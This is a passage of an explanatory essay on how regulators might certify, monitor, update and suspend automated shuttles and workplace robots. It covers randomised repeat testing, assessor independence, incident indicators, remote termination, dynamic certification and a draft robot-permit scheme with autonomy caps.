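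An assessor can detect ratings that are too high by repeating a modest number of tests chosen at random. Suppose the company reports 200 ratings, of which 10 are too high. If the assessor repeats 20 tests, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one of the 10 is among them. With 50 tests, the chance is 95 per cent. The company must not know which tests will be repeated until it has submitted all its ratings, or it could take special care over those tests.

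Repeating agreed tests shows whether the applicant reported the results correctly, but a vehicle tuned to those tests will pass again when the assessor repeats them. It is better to agree on ranges, such as walking speeds from 0.5 to 3 m/s, and let the assessor pick the values after the applicant has frozen the software.

Detailed results can reveal to competitors how a company's sensors and software work, so confidentiality is a legitimate concern. But a rating omits much of what an assessor needs. Two shuttles that stop 1.6 m and 2.4 m from the dummy are both rated "acceptable", although the first exceeds the minimum distance by only 10 cm. The assessor could read the full records at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the ratings. The company would have trouble objecting on principle, since de Gelder and Op den Camp already want companies to upload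 detailed driving data once their vehicles are in service.

Access to the software matters even more than access to the records. An assessor who has only the vehicle can test it only physically, which rules out the most dangerous cases and any large random sample. The company could supply the software in a form that runs but cannot be read, or run the assessor's scenarios on its own computers while the assessor watches. Both methods protect the source code, but the assessor would have to confirm that the tested version is the one in the vehicle.

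Certification becomes harder when one company writes the driving software and another builds the vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs, British officials have discussed approving the driving system as a separate unit, which could then go into several vehicle types without a full review each time. They also listed drawbacks, including suppliers who might withhold information and uncertainty about which company is legally responsible. Approving the software alone would not be enough, because the shuttle's detector would report the same pedestrian too late if the vehicle had weaker brakes.

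The assessor can have a conflict of interest too. If the shuttle company chooses and pays its assessor, a strict assessor may lose the next contract to a more lenient one. The authority can reduce this pressure by collecting a fee from every applicant and assigning the assessors itself. It could also have a second assessor repeat a few reviews each year. These measures are useful even when there is no deliberate fraud, because an assessor who wants to be helpful may accept too many explanations for a failed run.

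### Reports and limits after approval

In the 2020 proposal, approval may depend on continuous monitoring. The uploaded driving data let the authority see whether the vehicle is still safe and reveal situations that the original tests left out. De Gelder and Op den Camp argue that an incomplete assessment method should not keep a vehicle off the road if it has proved safe in all currently known conditions. This is reasonable for a slow shuttle on one route but harder to defend for a large fleet, because thousands of vehicles could meet the same unknown condition before anyone has analysed the first incident.

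Regulators are still working out what manufacturers should report. European manufacturers already have to report safety-critical occurrences immediately. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed changes to the UN rules in October 2026, including objective criteria for each class of occurrence and a formal process by which a finding can trigger a review of the approval.

Crashes are too rare to serve as the only warning, so the Commission also wants to measure events that precede them. Its researchers tested such indicators on an American collection of driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. The time left before a collision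 scored 0.832. However, the recordings show human drivers, and an automated vehicle may fail without following anyone too closely. The shuttle's most important failure, its failure to detect a pedestrian, would not affect either indicator until she was already in danger.

In the United States, NHTSA (2026) asked in March to continue its incident reporting for automated driving and advanced driver assistance for another three years, with simpler requirements focused on safety-critical information. It received 14 comments and then applied to reinstate the programme, according to its later notice. Where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such reports may be the regulator's first independent sign of a problem.

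### Updates, retraining and suspension

An approval covers the version that the assessor examined. For the shuttle, the certificate could state in advance what each kind of change or event requires. The rules below are an example:

| Change or event | Immediate action | Condition for normal service |
|---|---|---|
| New tyres or brake pads | Keep the shuttle in the depot | Braking measurements meet the safety plan |
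| Retrained detector | Keep the approved version in service | New detection tests, including the assessor's fresh cases |
| New bus shelter beside the route | Slow down near it | New check of the sight lines |
| Shuttle passes within 0.5 m of a pedestrian while moving | Limit all shuttles to 15 km/h | Cause found and the safety plan revised |
| Shuttle hits a pedestrian | Stop all shuttles with the same software | Cause corrected, tests repeated, authority agrees |

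The last two rows apply to every shuttle because all of them share the same software. If one shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian because of a particular shadow, every other shuttle would probably miss her in the same shadow. When a human bus driver fails to notice a pedestrian, there is usually no reason to take every other driver off the road.

The company should be able to keep the approved version in service while it tests a new one, unless the old version has a dangerous fault. This reduces the pressure to rush. The company can also run the new detector in the background and examine the moments when the two versions disagree.

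Some systems are harder to separate into parts than the shuttle, whose braking evidence stays valid when the detector changes. In an end-to-end system, a single AI model does everything from perception to the driving decision. Retraining it may change any part of its driving, so the applicant has to repeat the tests for every part. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned that it is difficult to see how these systems decide, reproduce their behaviour and find the cause of an accident.

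Suspending a large fleet is a technical operation as well as a legal one. British officials use the term remote termination for a command that disables the automated driving functions until someone withdraws it. The shuttles would need a safe place to stop first, since a hundred of them halting in traffic at once could block an ambulance. The Commission has proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures across a fleet. The British officials also noticed that the new rules don't provide for switching a system back on after a fault has been cleared. The manufacturer, which loses money every day its fleet is suspended, may therefore disagree with the authority about who can end the suspension.

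### Dynamic certification

All these arrangements start with an approval and then deal with changes to it. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose treating revision as normal. A certificate would list each permitted use with the context in which it is allowed, such as carrying passengers on the mapped route in daylight. Developers and regulators would add, narrow or remove these pairs as they learned more.

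Testing has three stages, and a system can move between them in either direction. In early-phase testing, developers check the system in a laboratory and build a model of its behaviour. In transitional testing, they put it into difficult, closely controlled situations to find out where it fails. In confirmatory testing, people use it under real conditions with heavy monitoring, which developers reduce as they gain confidence. This stage can also show that a system works as designed but isn't what its users wanted. For example, a safe shuttle might wait so long at each crossing that passengers would rather walk.

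The model lets designers examine a decision before they build anything. In the paper's example, a delivery drone must land wherever it is if it loses its radio connection, and it could land on a delivery robot. Suppose a trip crosses 20 city blocks, the drone loses its connection with probability *p* on each, and a robot is below it in 5 per cent of landings. The chance of a dangerous landing is

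P(danger) = 0.05 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^20).

In a suburb, where *p* might be 0.1 per cent, the risk is about 0.1 per cent per trip. Among a city's tall concrete buildings, where *p* might be 1 per cent, it is 0.9 per cent. If the authority accepts at most 0.5 per cent, the drone can fly in the suburb but not in the city. By the same formula, the designers could serve the city if they reduced *p* to about 0.5 per cent. Another option in the paper is to have the drone land only on prepared roofs, where there are no robots.

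Bakirtzis and colleagues use a fuller version of this model, a parametric Markov decision process. It describes how the system's actions and chance move it from one state to another, and it leaves uncertain probabilities such as *p* open until tests supply them. Its results depend on which states are listed, so if nobody has included a child on the roof, the model will treat every roof landing as safe.

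They compare the process with American drug approval, in which regulators first permit limited use under supervision and broaden it as evidence accumulates. The comparison supports gradual approval, but pedestrians near an experimental shuttle, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part. Transitional tests that deliberately seek difficult situations should therefore take place where the public is absent or well protected. The authority can narrow a permission as soon as there is a credible warning, but should widen one only after new tests.

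### Draft certificates for robots

The company Wybe Labs proposes applying a similar idea to robots in individual workplaces. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, present its three layers of review. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and none of the company's schemes is an adopted standard.

The bottom layer uses a Google DeepMind benchmark to test whether the robot's AI model stays within physical safety limits. In the next layer, CRAB, an independent body would examine the complete robot. The top layer, LEA-1:2026, is a draft on which the company invited comments until 30 November 2026. It would authorise one robot to do one type of task at one site. A robot permitted to carry boxes in a warehouse would need separate permission to carry meals in a care home, even if its abilities had not changed.

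The paper's imaginary meal robot shows why the CRAB result is a profile instead of a single score. The robot's weighted average is 857, but it scores only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the example's minimum of 750. The outcome is therefore conditional, and the robot starts work under supervision. Demerit points for a vehicle would benefit from similar minimums, so that many good ratings could not make up for a potentially fatal weakness.

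LEA also limits how independently a robot may work according to how it learns. The draft's scale runs from A0 (remote control) to A5 (full autonomy). A robot can reach A4 if its software is frozen or its updates pass through a formal check. A robot that keeps learning at its site can reach only A3, and one that learns from a whole fleet only A2, unless each site checks the updates. These caps address the risk that a robot that learns on the job may soon differ from the one the assessor tested. They do not show which new behaviour the robot has acquired, so the operator still needs to repeat tests.

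To move from provisional to earned status at level A3 in the meal-robot example, a robot needs at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, a correct response to at least 98 per cent of exceptions, and no unresolved incident involving a near miss, an injury or worse. Eide and Holt describe these values as informed proposals without empirical validation. However, 400 hours is too short to show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot meets the intervention limit. The limit allows one intervention in that time, but even with none, the operator could claim only that the rate is below 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. Showing that it is below 0.25 would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention.

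The draft has clear rules for withdrawing a permission: a near miss or minor injury suspends it automatically, and an injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it. Automatic suspension prevents a manager from putting off an awkward decision, but it gives staff who depend on the robot to get through a shift a reason not to report a near miss. The robot's own records should therefore count as reports, and somebody outside the site should read them. Outside review is particularly important because the site operator and a named responsible person would grant the permission, and the operator benefits if the robot keeps working.
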